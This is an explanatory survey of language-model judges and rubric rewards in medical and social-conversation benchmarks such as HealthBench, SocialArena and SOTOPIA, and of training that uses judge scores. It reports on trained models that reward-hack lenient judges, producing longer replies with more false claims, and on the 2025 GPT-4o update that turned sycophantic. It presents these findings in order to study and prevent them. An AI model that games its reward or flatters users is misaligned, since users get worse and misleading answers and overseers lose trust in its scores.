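A rubric turns a reply into a number, so developers can also use it as a reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B in this way. The model wrote 16 replies to each medical question, GPT-4o-mini graded them with a rubric for that question, and training made the better-scoring replies more likely. The researchers had GPT-4o write the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria each. One version of the reward was a weighted share:

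reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. In the version that worked best, the judge instead read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10.

Training with rubric rewards raised the model's HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's score without a rubric. A further experiment compared physicians' rubrics with ones written by a model, using 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

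| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and adding a rubric based on that answer raised it by another 4.2. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the model-written ones. That is encouraging for developers who can't afford physicians, although the model still needed a good answer to base its rubrics on.

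In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the final HealthBench replies, so some of the gain could have come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to pass. The gain was smaller, at 7%, on a multiple-choice science test, where grading leaves little room for this.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without getting better at what the reward should measure. They trained versions of the same small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they used three stronger judges from different companies to check the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met.

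When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly marked as met early in training and 65% by the end. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. When gpt-oss-120b was the grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

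Both training judges made the same three kinds of mistake. They accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the reply never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Each kind accounted for about a third of the cases.

Even with a better judge, a model can still exploit the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong judges compare replies from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the medical rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

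The likely reason is that it's easier to list what a reply should contain than every way it can go wrong. Criteria that reward including something made up 90% of the weight in these rubrics and 76% in HealthBench. The model learned to write longer replies with more claims, and more of those claims were false. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' own replies on HealthBench in 2025. This imbalance may also help explain that result, since a busy doctor may give the right advice in three sentences and miss most of the rubric's points.

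No people rated the replies in this comparison, so it shows only that the same judges gave conflicting results with and without the rubric. The judges' known bias toward long answers can't explain the conflict, because without the rubric they preferred the shorter replies. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would remove the problem.

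One difficulty is that a reply can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. In the chest-pain example, a reply that never mentions an ambulance can still score 11/20 = 0.55 by meeting the other three positive criteria. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only when a reply meets every criterion in the group. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't tailor its replies to a fixed list. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but can't add a missing one, such as a penalty for a dangerous dose. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

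## Choosing the better reply in a social situation

A doctor can usually name something that a good reply about chest pain must contain, but a good reply in an awkward conversation between friends may have no such requirement. People can still read two replies and say which they prefer. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,676 such votes on 5,702 invented scenes and tested whether language models would choose the same way. The models matched the experts' choice less than half the time. How much this counts against them depends partly on whether each scene had a single right choice.

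### Two former colleagues in a café

In one scene from the SocialArena benchmark, Alex and Jamie used to work together at a technology company. Alex left three years ago to start a business, which has just raised money from investors. Jamie stayed, became a middle manager and now faces a reorganisation. When they meet for coffee, Jamie mentions the funding and Alex plays it down. Jamie then describes three departures with no replacements, three weekends of work in a row and emails at two in the morning. According to the scene description, Jamie isn't jealous but has started to reconsider his own position, and Alex, who speaks next, senses the tension.

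Suppose one model has Alex say, "Three weekends in a row? That's awful. How are you holding up?" (reply A). Another has Alex say, "You don't have to put up with that. If you ever want out, come and talk to me" (reply B). Both replies are kind and suit the character. To choose the better one, a judge has to infer what is on Jamie's mind.

| If Jamie | Better reply |
|---|---|
| wants someone to hear how bad things are | A |
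| hopes Alex will mention a job but won't ask | B |
| would take an offer as pity | A |
| has already decided to leave | B |

The scene leaves all four possibilities open. Jamie remarks that raising money is still better than depending on bosses, which could hint that he wants to leave. The remark could also make reply B sting, because Alex would then be the boss.

Most of the scenes are meant to be difficult in this way. The language model Qwen3-235B wrote them from templates that vary the characters' relationship, what they need and whether their interests conflict. Automatic filters and human reviewers then removed trivial quarrels and conflicts in which one side had much more at stake. The reviewers also checked that each scene allowed several plausible responses. This makes the scenes a good test of social skill, but it also makes one reply less likely to be clearly better.

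### How people voted

Each model writes the character's private thoughts before the reply. The thoughts cover whichever of seven kinds of mental state seem relevant: intentions, emotions, desires, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and implied meanings. At least three annotators then compare the two models' thoughts and replies. They answer A, B, both good or both poor, and must give specific reasons for each answer. The majority decides, and Wang and colleagues discard a scene if all three annotators differ.

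The annotators first studied written guidelines and worked examples. Some of the rules settle questions that people might otherwise argue about. A reply loses credit if it makes a compromise that keeps the peace now but makes the character look weak, or if it shows sympathy for someone who has cheated or stolen. It also loses credit for invented facts. For example, reply A would be marked down if Alex put down a cup in it, because the coffee hasn't arrived yet. Reviewers checked part of each annotator's work, and Wang and colleagues threw out the annotator's batch if less than 75% of that part passed. Recruiting and training the annotators cost $132,400, or about $7.50 per vote, so a judge that could replace them would save a lot of money.

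Even with this training, the annotators often disagreed. All three gave the same answer for 39% of scenes, two of the three agreed for 53%, and all three differed for 8%. Two annotators picked at random therefore agreed about 57% of the time (39% plus a third of 53%). Answer A got 39% of the votes and B got 44%, which leaves 17% for the other two. Two people guessing in those proportions would agree about 36% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues call the consistency high because three people guessing evenly among four answers would all agree only 6% of the time, but the annotators didn't use the four answers evenly.

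### How the judges did

For the judge test, three experts labelled 152 of the scenes and cross-checked one another's work. Single annotators and four language models then labelled the same scenes.

| Rater | Same label as the experts | Same reasons as the experts |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 20.4% |
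| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% | 25.0% |

With 152 scenes, the models' label scores have a sampling error of about plus or minus eight points. The best and worst models differ by only three scenes, so their ranking is not meaningful. But the gap of about 39 points between the models and the annotators is far too large to be due to chance.

The annotators' 83.6% is also well above the 57% agreement between two annotators in the full set. A label settled by three experts is less erratic than one person's vote. The cross-checking may also have favoured clearer cases, but those should have helped the models too.

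It is harder to say how bad 44% is. Guessing evenly among the four labels would score 25%. But if the experts used the labels in the same proportions as the annotators, always answering B would also score about 44%, and tossing a coin between A and B would score 41%.

Two different kinds of judge could get this score. One might always name a winner and choose correctly in 53% of the scenes that have one, which is barely better than chance. The other might answer "both good" for 45% of scenes and be right on about a tenth of those, but match the experts on 72% of the rest. The second could still be useful to a developer who ignored its ties. Wang and colleagues don't report which labels the models gave, so their results don't show which kind of judge the models were. Earlier evidence suggests the first. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that judges named a winner about as often when people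 disagreed as when they agreed. But those judges are now old, and they were comparing answers to ordinary chatbot requests.

The models also had less guidance than the annotators. The annotators had guidelines, worked examples and feedback, while the published judging prompt discusses only one example, a quarrelling couple. The prompt tells the judge to value empathy, to expect moods to change gradually and not to excuse wrongdoing, but it doesn't mention invented facts or compromises that look weak. Some of the models' errors may come from not having the annotators' rules, and a fairer test would give them the same guidelines and examples. The four models are also older than the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models that took the Japanese version of HealthBench, so the best judges of late 2026 may do better.

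The test is also limited because each model writes only one reply. The annotators often commented on whether a reply would repair or strengthen a relationship, but nobody saw how Jamie would answer. Wang and colleagues chose single replies mainly because longer conversations cost more to annotate. In SOTOPIA, an older test, characters instead pursue their goals over a whole conversation.

### The right label for the wrong reason

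The last column of the table measures whether a rater gave the same reasons as the experts. A judge choosing between two replies can often guess correctly, so its explanation may reveal more than its choice does. The measure comes from earlier work by several of the same researchers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly 20% to 30% of models' correct choices came with a flawed explanation. In one example, a model prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure, when the real problem is that the other answer gets the history wrong.

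To compare two explanations, a language model extracts the main arguments from each and looks for matches. It then calculates an F1 score as in ROUGE-L, but over arguments instead of words. An F1 of at least 0.5 counts as agreement.

Suppose the experts prefer reply A because it acknowledges that Jamie is exhausted and because reply B makes Alex sound superior. A judge also prefers A and gives three reasons: it acknowledges the exhaustion, it invites Jamie to say more, and it doesn't rush to fix things. Only one reason matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, which counts as disagreement. If the judge had left out its third reason, F1 would have been 0.5, which counts as agreement. So an extra reason can turn agreement into disagreement even if it is a good one. Scoring replies against a single reference reply has long had the same problem.

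The measure also depends on a language model to decide which arguments match. In a check, the version the researchers adopted judged 42 of 49 examples correctly. The annotators had learned to write a particular kind of comment, which probably made their comments easier to match with the experts'.

These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but the difference is large. When the models chose the same label as the experts, they shared the experts' reasons in at most 35% to 58% of scenes, compared with 91% for the annotators. Some of the models' correct labels were therefore probably lucky guesses.

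### Understanding a situation and acting on it

The annotators also commented on what they disliked about the replies. Wang and colleagues had a language model break the comments into 51,203 judgments, which they grouped under 100 criteria. Six of the ten most common criteria concern what the character does, such as settling the matter or calming a conflict, and most of the judgments under these six are negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that models perceive social situations well enough but fail to act usefully on what they perceive.

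The comments don't fully support this. Sixty of the 100 criteria concern behaviour, so we would expect six of the top ten to concern it even if each behaviour criterion were no more likely than any other to rank there. Comments on the models' understanding were mostly negative too. The guidelines also required annotators to credit a correct insight only if it led to a better reply, so a weak reply could count against the thinking behind it.

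If the conclusion is right, it matters for judges as well as for the models that write the replies. A judge could work out exactly how Jamie feels and still misjudge which reply would help, so researchers' separate tests of reading a speaker's beliefs from a transcript cover only part of what a judge has to do. Annotators who want to see problems solved may prefer reply B, while others may think it comes too early.

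### When experts agree about empathy

Model judges have done much better on more specific questions about supportive conversations. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds. Three experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 21 questions about them, such as how far the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in ratings more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating. It is slightly easier to agree with a median of three ratings than with a single expert, but Gemini was clearly close to expert level.

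Experts agreed most on things a reader can point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 for giving practical advice and 0.69 for encouraging the other person to say more, but only 0.43 for showing understanding through paraphrase. Kumar and colleagues think agreement falls when raters have to guess at intentions, which a transcript doesn't show.

The model mostly agreed more with the experts when the experts agreed more with each other. An important exception was judging whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, where the experts' median kappa was 0.49 and the model's was 0.17. Developers of a support chatbot would particularly want a judge to catch replies that dismiss emotions.

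The experts' ratings are also an imperfect guide to how a reply felt to the person who received it. For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had sought support. Agreement with those ratings was lower for the experts (median kappa 0.11) than for untrained crowdworkers (0.33). The crowdworkers may have agreed more only because they and the support seekers both rated generously.

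Sometimes the main difficulty is that experts disagree about the labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how assistants respond when users disagree with them. The judge's kappa with one expert was 0.52 for labels of what happened to the disputed claim, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts.

### When more than one label is right

So far, agreement with people has meant matching the one label they gave. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can mislead developers when one person would accept several labels for the same item, which the paper calls rating indeterminacy. Unlike disagreement between people, it can occur with a single rater, for example when the instructions are vague or the conversation leaves out something important.

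Asking people to pick one reply hides whether they would also have accepted the other. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer reply A and 40 prefer reply B. They might each think their choice is the only reasonable one, or they might all find both replies reasonable and have picked one because they had to. The votes are the same in both cases, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that no calculation on the votes alone can recover which replies people would have accepted.

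Their remedy is to ask people and judges for every label they consider reasonable. This can change which judge a developer picks. In an invented example, people and two judges label ten replies as "tactless" or "fine".

| Labels that people find reasonable | Number of replies | People's single label | Judge X's single label | Judge Y's single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "tactless" | 2 | Tactless | Tactless | Tactless |
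| Either | 4 | Fine | Tactless | Fine |
| Only "fine" | 4 | Fine | Fine | Fine |

When each judge gives one label per reply, judge X agrees with people on six replies and judge Y agrees on all ten, so the developer would choose Y. Now suppose each judge gives every label it accepts. X accepts the same labels as people do for all ten replies; it differed on four before only because it had to pick one label. Y accepts only "fine" for the middle four.

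If the developer wants to hold back any reply that could reasonably be called tactless, six of the ten should be held back, going by the raters' answers. Judge X holds back all six, but judge Y holds back only two of them. If the developer wants to hold back only replies that nobody could reasonably call fine, both judges get all ten right. Collecting every acceptable label therefore lets the developer decide how to handle the doubtful cases, rather than leaving that to the way the raters leaned.

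Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on eleven rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges chosen by their agreement with single labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the new method. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at rating toxicity and Mistral Small ranked seventh when people had to give one label. When the comparison counted every acceptable label, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which texts to block matched people's decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small's did.

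These larger effects partly rest on an assumption. In the existing datasets, each person gave only one label per item, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other labels those people would have accepted. They varied the chance that someone who gave a negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. Until that chance reached about 20% to 30%, the best measure based on single labels chose judges almost as good as those the new method chose. That measure compares the spread of people's votes with that of the judge's answers, instead of reducing the votes to one winner. Developers who can't collect new labels can therefore avoid much of the problem by keeping the individual votes.

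Reducing human raters' votes to one label can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagreed about code summaries or descriptions of code changes, judges compared with the pooled label often appeared to match or surpass people.

SocialArena pools its votes too. Wang and colleagues discarded the scenes on which all three annotators differed, but in about 57% of the rest, one annotator had still voted against the majority. Even with a "both good" label, some scenes have more than one reasonable answer. Someone who likes both replies to Jamie but slightly prefers the first could reasonably answer "A" or "both good", and a judge is marked wrong if it picks the one that wasn't recorded. Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters exactly when to choose a tie. For data that already has single labels, they suggest asking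 raters for every acceptable label on a small sample. In their experiments, 100 such paired ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as with a full set. At SocialArena's average price per vote, 100 extra ratings would cost about $750.

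## Training social agents on a judge's scores

The votes on Alex and Jamie covered one reply at a time, so they didn't show how the meeting over coffee ended. In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), two characters talked through a whole situation, and GPT-4 then scored what each had achieved. Other researchers soon used such scores to train models, but GPT-4's scores for the trained models rose faster than people's ratings did.

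### Private goals and seven scores

In one SOTOPIA scenario, someone on a patio is selling an antique chair for $100 to an interested buyer. The seller's private goal is to get $90 and the buyer's is to pay $80, so they cannot both get what they want. Language models or people can play the characters, who each have an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Friends and relatives know everything about each other except the secrets, while strangers know nothing. The characters take up to 20 turns in total, and on each turn a character can speak, gesture, act physically, do nothing or leave. Zhou and colleagues matched each of 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters, which gave 450 tasks.

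Afterwards, the judge scores each character on seven dimensions. To test GPT-4 as the judge, Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers also score 200 of the conversations. The last two columns give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average of several workers' scores, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | Models playing | People playing |
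|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved their goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | Money or other material benefits gained or lost | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of law or good manners | 0.33 | 0.42 |
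| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave a secret away | 0.22 | Not reported |

GPT-4 did best on goals, but the scenario told it what each character wanted, which a judge of real conversations would have to infer. Even with that help, a correlation of 0.71 means that one set of scores accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference. A judge whose scores were always two points above people's would still have a correlation of 1, and GPT-4 tended to score higher than people when it disagreed with them. It was often more lenient about broken rules and leaked secrets, where leniency could do the most harm.

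The crowdworkers didn't agree closely with one another either. Their agreement was 0.503 on Randolph's kappa, which assumes guesses would spread evenly over the labels. Averaging several workers' scores removes some of this noise, but part of GPT-4's apparent error may still come from errors in those scores.

One result supports using GPT-4 as a judge. On the 20 hardest tasks, it gave people playing the characters about 6 out of 10 for achieving their goals and gave GPT-4 playing them 4.85, so it did not simply favour its own conversations. People also bargained better. GPT-4 sometimes opened at its target price of $454, so any haggling took it over the target, while a person in the same position opened at $400. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could, with some caution, stand in for human raters on some dimensions, especially goals.

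### Training on conversations that GPT-4 scored highly

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the judge's scores to select training data for improving Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote new scenarios, pairs of models acted them out, and GPT-4 scored how far each character had achieved its goal. Mistral-7B then learned to imitate the highest-scoring conversations. Wang and colleagues used only the goal score because GPT-4 and people had agreed most on it.

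In the first stage, the small model learned from conversations in which GPT-4, a stronger model, played both characters. In the second, the newly trained model played both characters and learned from the top 20% of its own conversations on each task.

To test the result, each model talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 conversations drawn from 14 hard scenarios. GPT-4 and human annotators both scored the goals:

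| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then on its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained model almost as highly as the GPT-4 agent, but people rated it almost a full point lower. In a larger sample of 140 conversations in the same scenarios, the gap in GPT-4's scores was wider, with 5.34 for the trained model and 5.92 for the GPT-4 agent.

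### Real improvement and exploited error

One can think of a judge's score as the rating people would give plus an error:

judge's score = people's rating + judge's error

Conversations with high scores tend to be good ones, but they also tend to be ones that the judge overrates. Picking the best scores therefore picks both. If the errors are unrelated to how good a conversation is, the real share of a selected conversation's lead over the average is:

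real share = variance of people's ratings / (variance of people's ratings + variance of judge's errors)

Under that assumption, the real share equals the square of the correlation, which is about half for the original test's correlation of 0.71. If the judge scores the selected conversations two points above average, people would on average rate them only about one point above average.

This alone doesn't explain why the gap is wider in the trained model's new conversations. The gap widens when the judge overrates something the model can reproduce, such as a warm closing line or a claim that everything is settled. Each round of training then makes that habit more common. If the judge's errors were random, the model would have nothing to learn from them.

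The trained model scored 2.46 points higher than the original Mistral-7B when GPT-4 rated them, and 1.40 points higher when people did. So people confirmed about 57% of the gain, and the other 1.06 points came from GPT-4 overrating the trained model more than it overrated the original.

Most of the extra overrating, 0.91 points, appeared in the first stage, when the model imitated GPT-4. The second stage raised the score GPT-4 gave by 0.89 and people's rating by 0.74, so most of that gain was real. This is a little surprising, because the second stage is the clearer case of a model learning from its own best-scoring attempts. Perhaps a small model learns GPT-4's style more easily than its skill, and GPT-4 gives higher scores for that style.

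The conversation partner's ratings suggest another possible reason. When GPT-4 talked to GPT-3.5, people rated GPT-4 at 5.25 for achieving its goal and GPT-3.5 at 3.64. When the fully trained model took GPT-4's place, it got 4.29 and GPT-3.5 got 5.55. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sides more often reached an agreement that suited both. But the partner gained more from the training than the trained model did, which would also happen if the model had learned to give way pleasantly. A judge that treats a friendly agreement as success for both sides would overrate such conversations. This is a guess, which could be tested by reading the conversations that GPT-4 overrated.

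These divisions are rough because there were only 28 conversations per model. People's goal ratings for the fully trained model were not significantly higher than for the original (p = 0.059) or lower than for GPT-4 (p = 0.213). Wang and colleagues also had to replace the ratings for roughly a fifth of the conversations because the annotators disagreed so strongly. But some of the improvement was real, because people rated the trained model significantly higher than the original on believability, relationships, social rules and the overall average, none of which the training had selected for.

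Both papers are dated, since the judge was a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and current small models are much better than Mistral-7B. But the same mechanism appeared in 2026 with rubric rewards for medical questions. Later work on SOTOPIA has tried to limit the damage by changing what the judge scores, what it returns, or whether training uses a judge at all.

### Finer scores and written criticism

SOTOPIA-RL (Yu and colleagues, 2025) scores each utterance instead of the whole conversation, and uses several dimensions instead of only progress toward the speaker's goal. A single score for the whole conversation gives a rude remark the same credit as the good offer that led to a sale despite it. Using several dimensions makes it harder for a model to earn a high reward by winning an argument in a way that damages a friendship. The scores still come from a language model, so a model in training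 can exploit the scorer's errors.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, later tested the published SOTOPIA-RL model with a different judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro. On all 450 tasks, SOTOPIA-RL scored 4.79 for goals, while Qwen3.5-4B, a small model without social training, scored 4.33. On the 70 hard tasks, SOTOPIA-RL scored 3.00 and Qwen3.5-4B scored 3.46, a difference that could be due to chance. SOTOPIA-RL also wrote nearly four times as much as Qwen3.5-4B. These results give little sign of a large advantage that carries over to a new judge and a new partner, though the two models have different origins, so this is not a before-and-after comparison.

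Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the judge's criticism as well as its score in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. Their model, DITTO, acts out a conversation, and the judge scores it and explains what went wrong on each dimension. The model then tries again with the criticism in its prompt, and training rewards the better attempts from both rounds. After training, the model works without criticism in its prompt.

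In one example, the model plays a seller who needs at least $17.30. Early in training, the judge marks it down for lines such as "Don't waste my time again". A hundred training steps later, the model is more polite, and the judge instead criticizes its convoluted bonus schemes. These criticisms are specific enough to act on, but the judge applies its standard inconsistently. Neither conversation ended in a sale, yet the judge gave the first 0 for financial benefit, calling the outcome neutral, and the second −2 for failing to close.

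Written criticism did help with one known weakness of a single score, which is that gains in some areas can outweigh a loss in another. For this reason, the same model became worse at keeping secrets when Sun and colleagues trained it on the score alone. It kept them better when the training included the criticism.

The overall gains are harder to interpret. The judge, GPT-5-nano, both trained the model and graded it:

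| Model | SOTOPIA score |
|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.277 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.300 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.310 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | 0.312 |
| Base model trained on the score alone | 0.423 |
| DITTO | 0.470 |

Three other models built to simulate people scored between 0.241 and 0.290. Both models trained on GPT-5-nano's scores were above 0.42, while every other model was at or below 0.312, including the much larger GPT-5.4 and a model trained on SOTOPIA scenarios with other scores. An eight-billion-parameter model may have become that much better than GPT-5.4 at social tasks, but it may also have learned what GPT-5-nano overrates. We can estimate how much each contributed to the gain for SOTOPIA-π, but not here, because we don't have human ratings of these conversations.

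### Juries and unfamiliar judges

A jury of several judges can reduce such errors, but only as far as the judges err differently. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although their SOTOPIA results rely on a single judge. If each of k judges has errors of the same variance, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the average error = variance of one judge's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

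Averaging the scores of three judges with unrelated errors cuts the variance to a third. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, three judges cut it only to two-thirds, and no number of judges can bring it below a half. When ρ is as high as Yang, Hou and Yang found for repeated verdicts by one model, five votes remove at most about 5% of the variance. The problem is worse in training than the formula suggests, because a model that can no longer raise its score by exploiting one judge's quirks can still raise it by doing what all the judges overrate.

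When using several judges, it is safer to keep them out of training and compare their verdicts afterwards. Gong and colleagues did this with TACT, a method that trains without a judge's scores. For each utterance by the small model, a larger model proposes a shorter wording and a different strategy. A simulated partner answers each version. A program then calculates how much the probability that the small model assigns to the text of the character's goal has risen, and divides this by the length of the utterance. The larger model uses the highest-scoring version to guide the small one.

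Three judges from different companies then scored the same saved conversations. The table shows the average goal scores over all 450 tasks. "Ordinary distillation" means learning from the larger model's feedback without the proposed revisions.

| Method | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.33 | 3.08 | 4.24 |
| Original model, told to be concise | 4.69 | 3.34 | 4.40 |
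| Ordinary distillation | 4.96 | 3.64 | 4.77 |
| TACT | 5.61 | 4.19 | 5.25 |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order, but their scores differ a lot. Kimi gives TACT 4.19, a lower score than DeepSeek gives the original model. A developer who required a score of 5 before release would therefore pass or fail the same conversations depending on the judge. On the 70 hard tasks, the judges all rank TACT first but disagree on the order of the other methods.

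TACT outscored the original model by 1.28 points when DeepSeek, the main judge, did the scoring, by 1.11 with Kimi and by 1.01 with GLM. Most of the gain therefore remains with a different judge, which is better evidence than DITTO's scores provide. All three judges could still share a bias, and Gong and colleagues say the result does not establish that the judges agree with people.

Training on the goal's probability instead of a judge's scores makes the signal less exposed to a judge's errors, but the signal is also a weak guide to which revision will work. When Gong and colleagues played 351 revisions through to the end of the conversation, the gain in the goal's probability had almost no rank correlation with the gain in the final goal score (0.03). Revisions that raised the goal's probability over the original utterance did lead to slightly better outcomes on average, by 0.15 points.

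### Conversations with a winner

The best evidence for SOTOPIA-style scores comes from games. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games, including Werewolves, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves through discussion. Each game's rules determine who wins, so no judge is needed. They also had Qwen3.8-27B score every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and compared the scores with the results of the 18 competitive games.

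In 92.5% of 15,501 pairs of players whose results differed, the player with the better result also had the higher average score, with ties counting as half. The judge's ranking of the ten models was almost identical to the ranking from the games (a Spearman correlation of 0.98).

But the judge could read the result in the transcript, so it could give the winner a high goal score without understanding how they played. Without the goal score, agreement fell to 81.0%. That is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, but knowing who won could have raised the other scores too. A fairer test would hide the result from the judge. The models were also fairly easy to rank, because they ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini.

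SocialGym's result is consistent with SOTOPIA-π's, because none of the ten models had trained on this judge's scores. In SOTOPIA-π, GPT-4 agreed well with people about the original Mistral-7B, but less well about models that had trained on GPT-4's scores.

Game results could replace the judge in training, which He and colleagues suggest as future work. Some social behaviour in the games can also be checked without a judge. In Chameleon, all the players but one know a secret word, and they have to show one another that they know it without giving it away. A program can check whether anyone says the word, which is more reliable than GPT-4's scores for secrets were. GPT-4o never gave the word as its clue but named it in the later discussion in 96% of its games. In a game played by GPT-5-mini, the clues were "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and a player then explained that they all pointed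 to rugby. The program would not have flagged the four clues alone, although they give away nearly as much.

Winning is also a narrow measure of success. In a bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half. This counts against the model because the other player ends up with more, but accepting less might be sensible between friends. He et al. acknowledge that resolving a disagreement or building trust has no clear winner.

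### The user's own approval

If outside judges misread what people want, developers could ask the people in the conversation instead. ChatGPT, for example, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A user knows things the transcript doesn't show, such as whether the advice addressed their real worry.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that gave this signal more weight. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

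According to that account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, but its explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic assistants.

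The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The user trial could hardly have revealed it because, like the new reward, it mainly measured whether people liked the replies. DITTO's results have a similar weakness, since the same judge supplied both the reward and the final score.

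Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Training had not optimised for their impressions, so these were a separate source of evidence, like the annotators' ratings in SOTOPIA-π. But the objection was vague and came from only a few people, while all the other measurements looked good, and OpenAI relied on the measurements. It later called this the wrong decision. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

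## Reading speakers' beliefs from a transcript

When a judge gets a social conversation wrong, its verdict doesn't show why. It may have misread what the speakers believed and wanted, or read them correctly and graded the reply badly. Researchers have tested these two steps separately, though mostly outside judging. Recent models are good at stating what someone believes when asked, but much less reliable at using that belief to predict what the person will do or to decide whether an action was reasonable.

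### A director, a searcher and a faulty map

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025; presented at SIGDIAL 2026) tests whether models can follow what two people believe as they talk. It uses recordings of a task in which a searcher walks through a set of rooms looking for coloured boxes. A director sits elsewhere and gives directions by voice from a map that contains mistakes, so the two can hold different beliefs about where things are.

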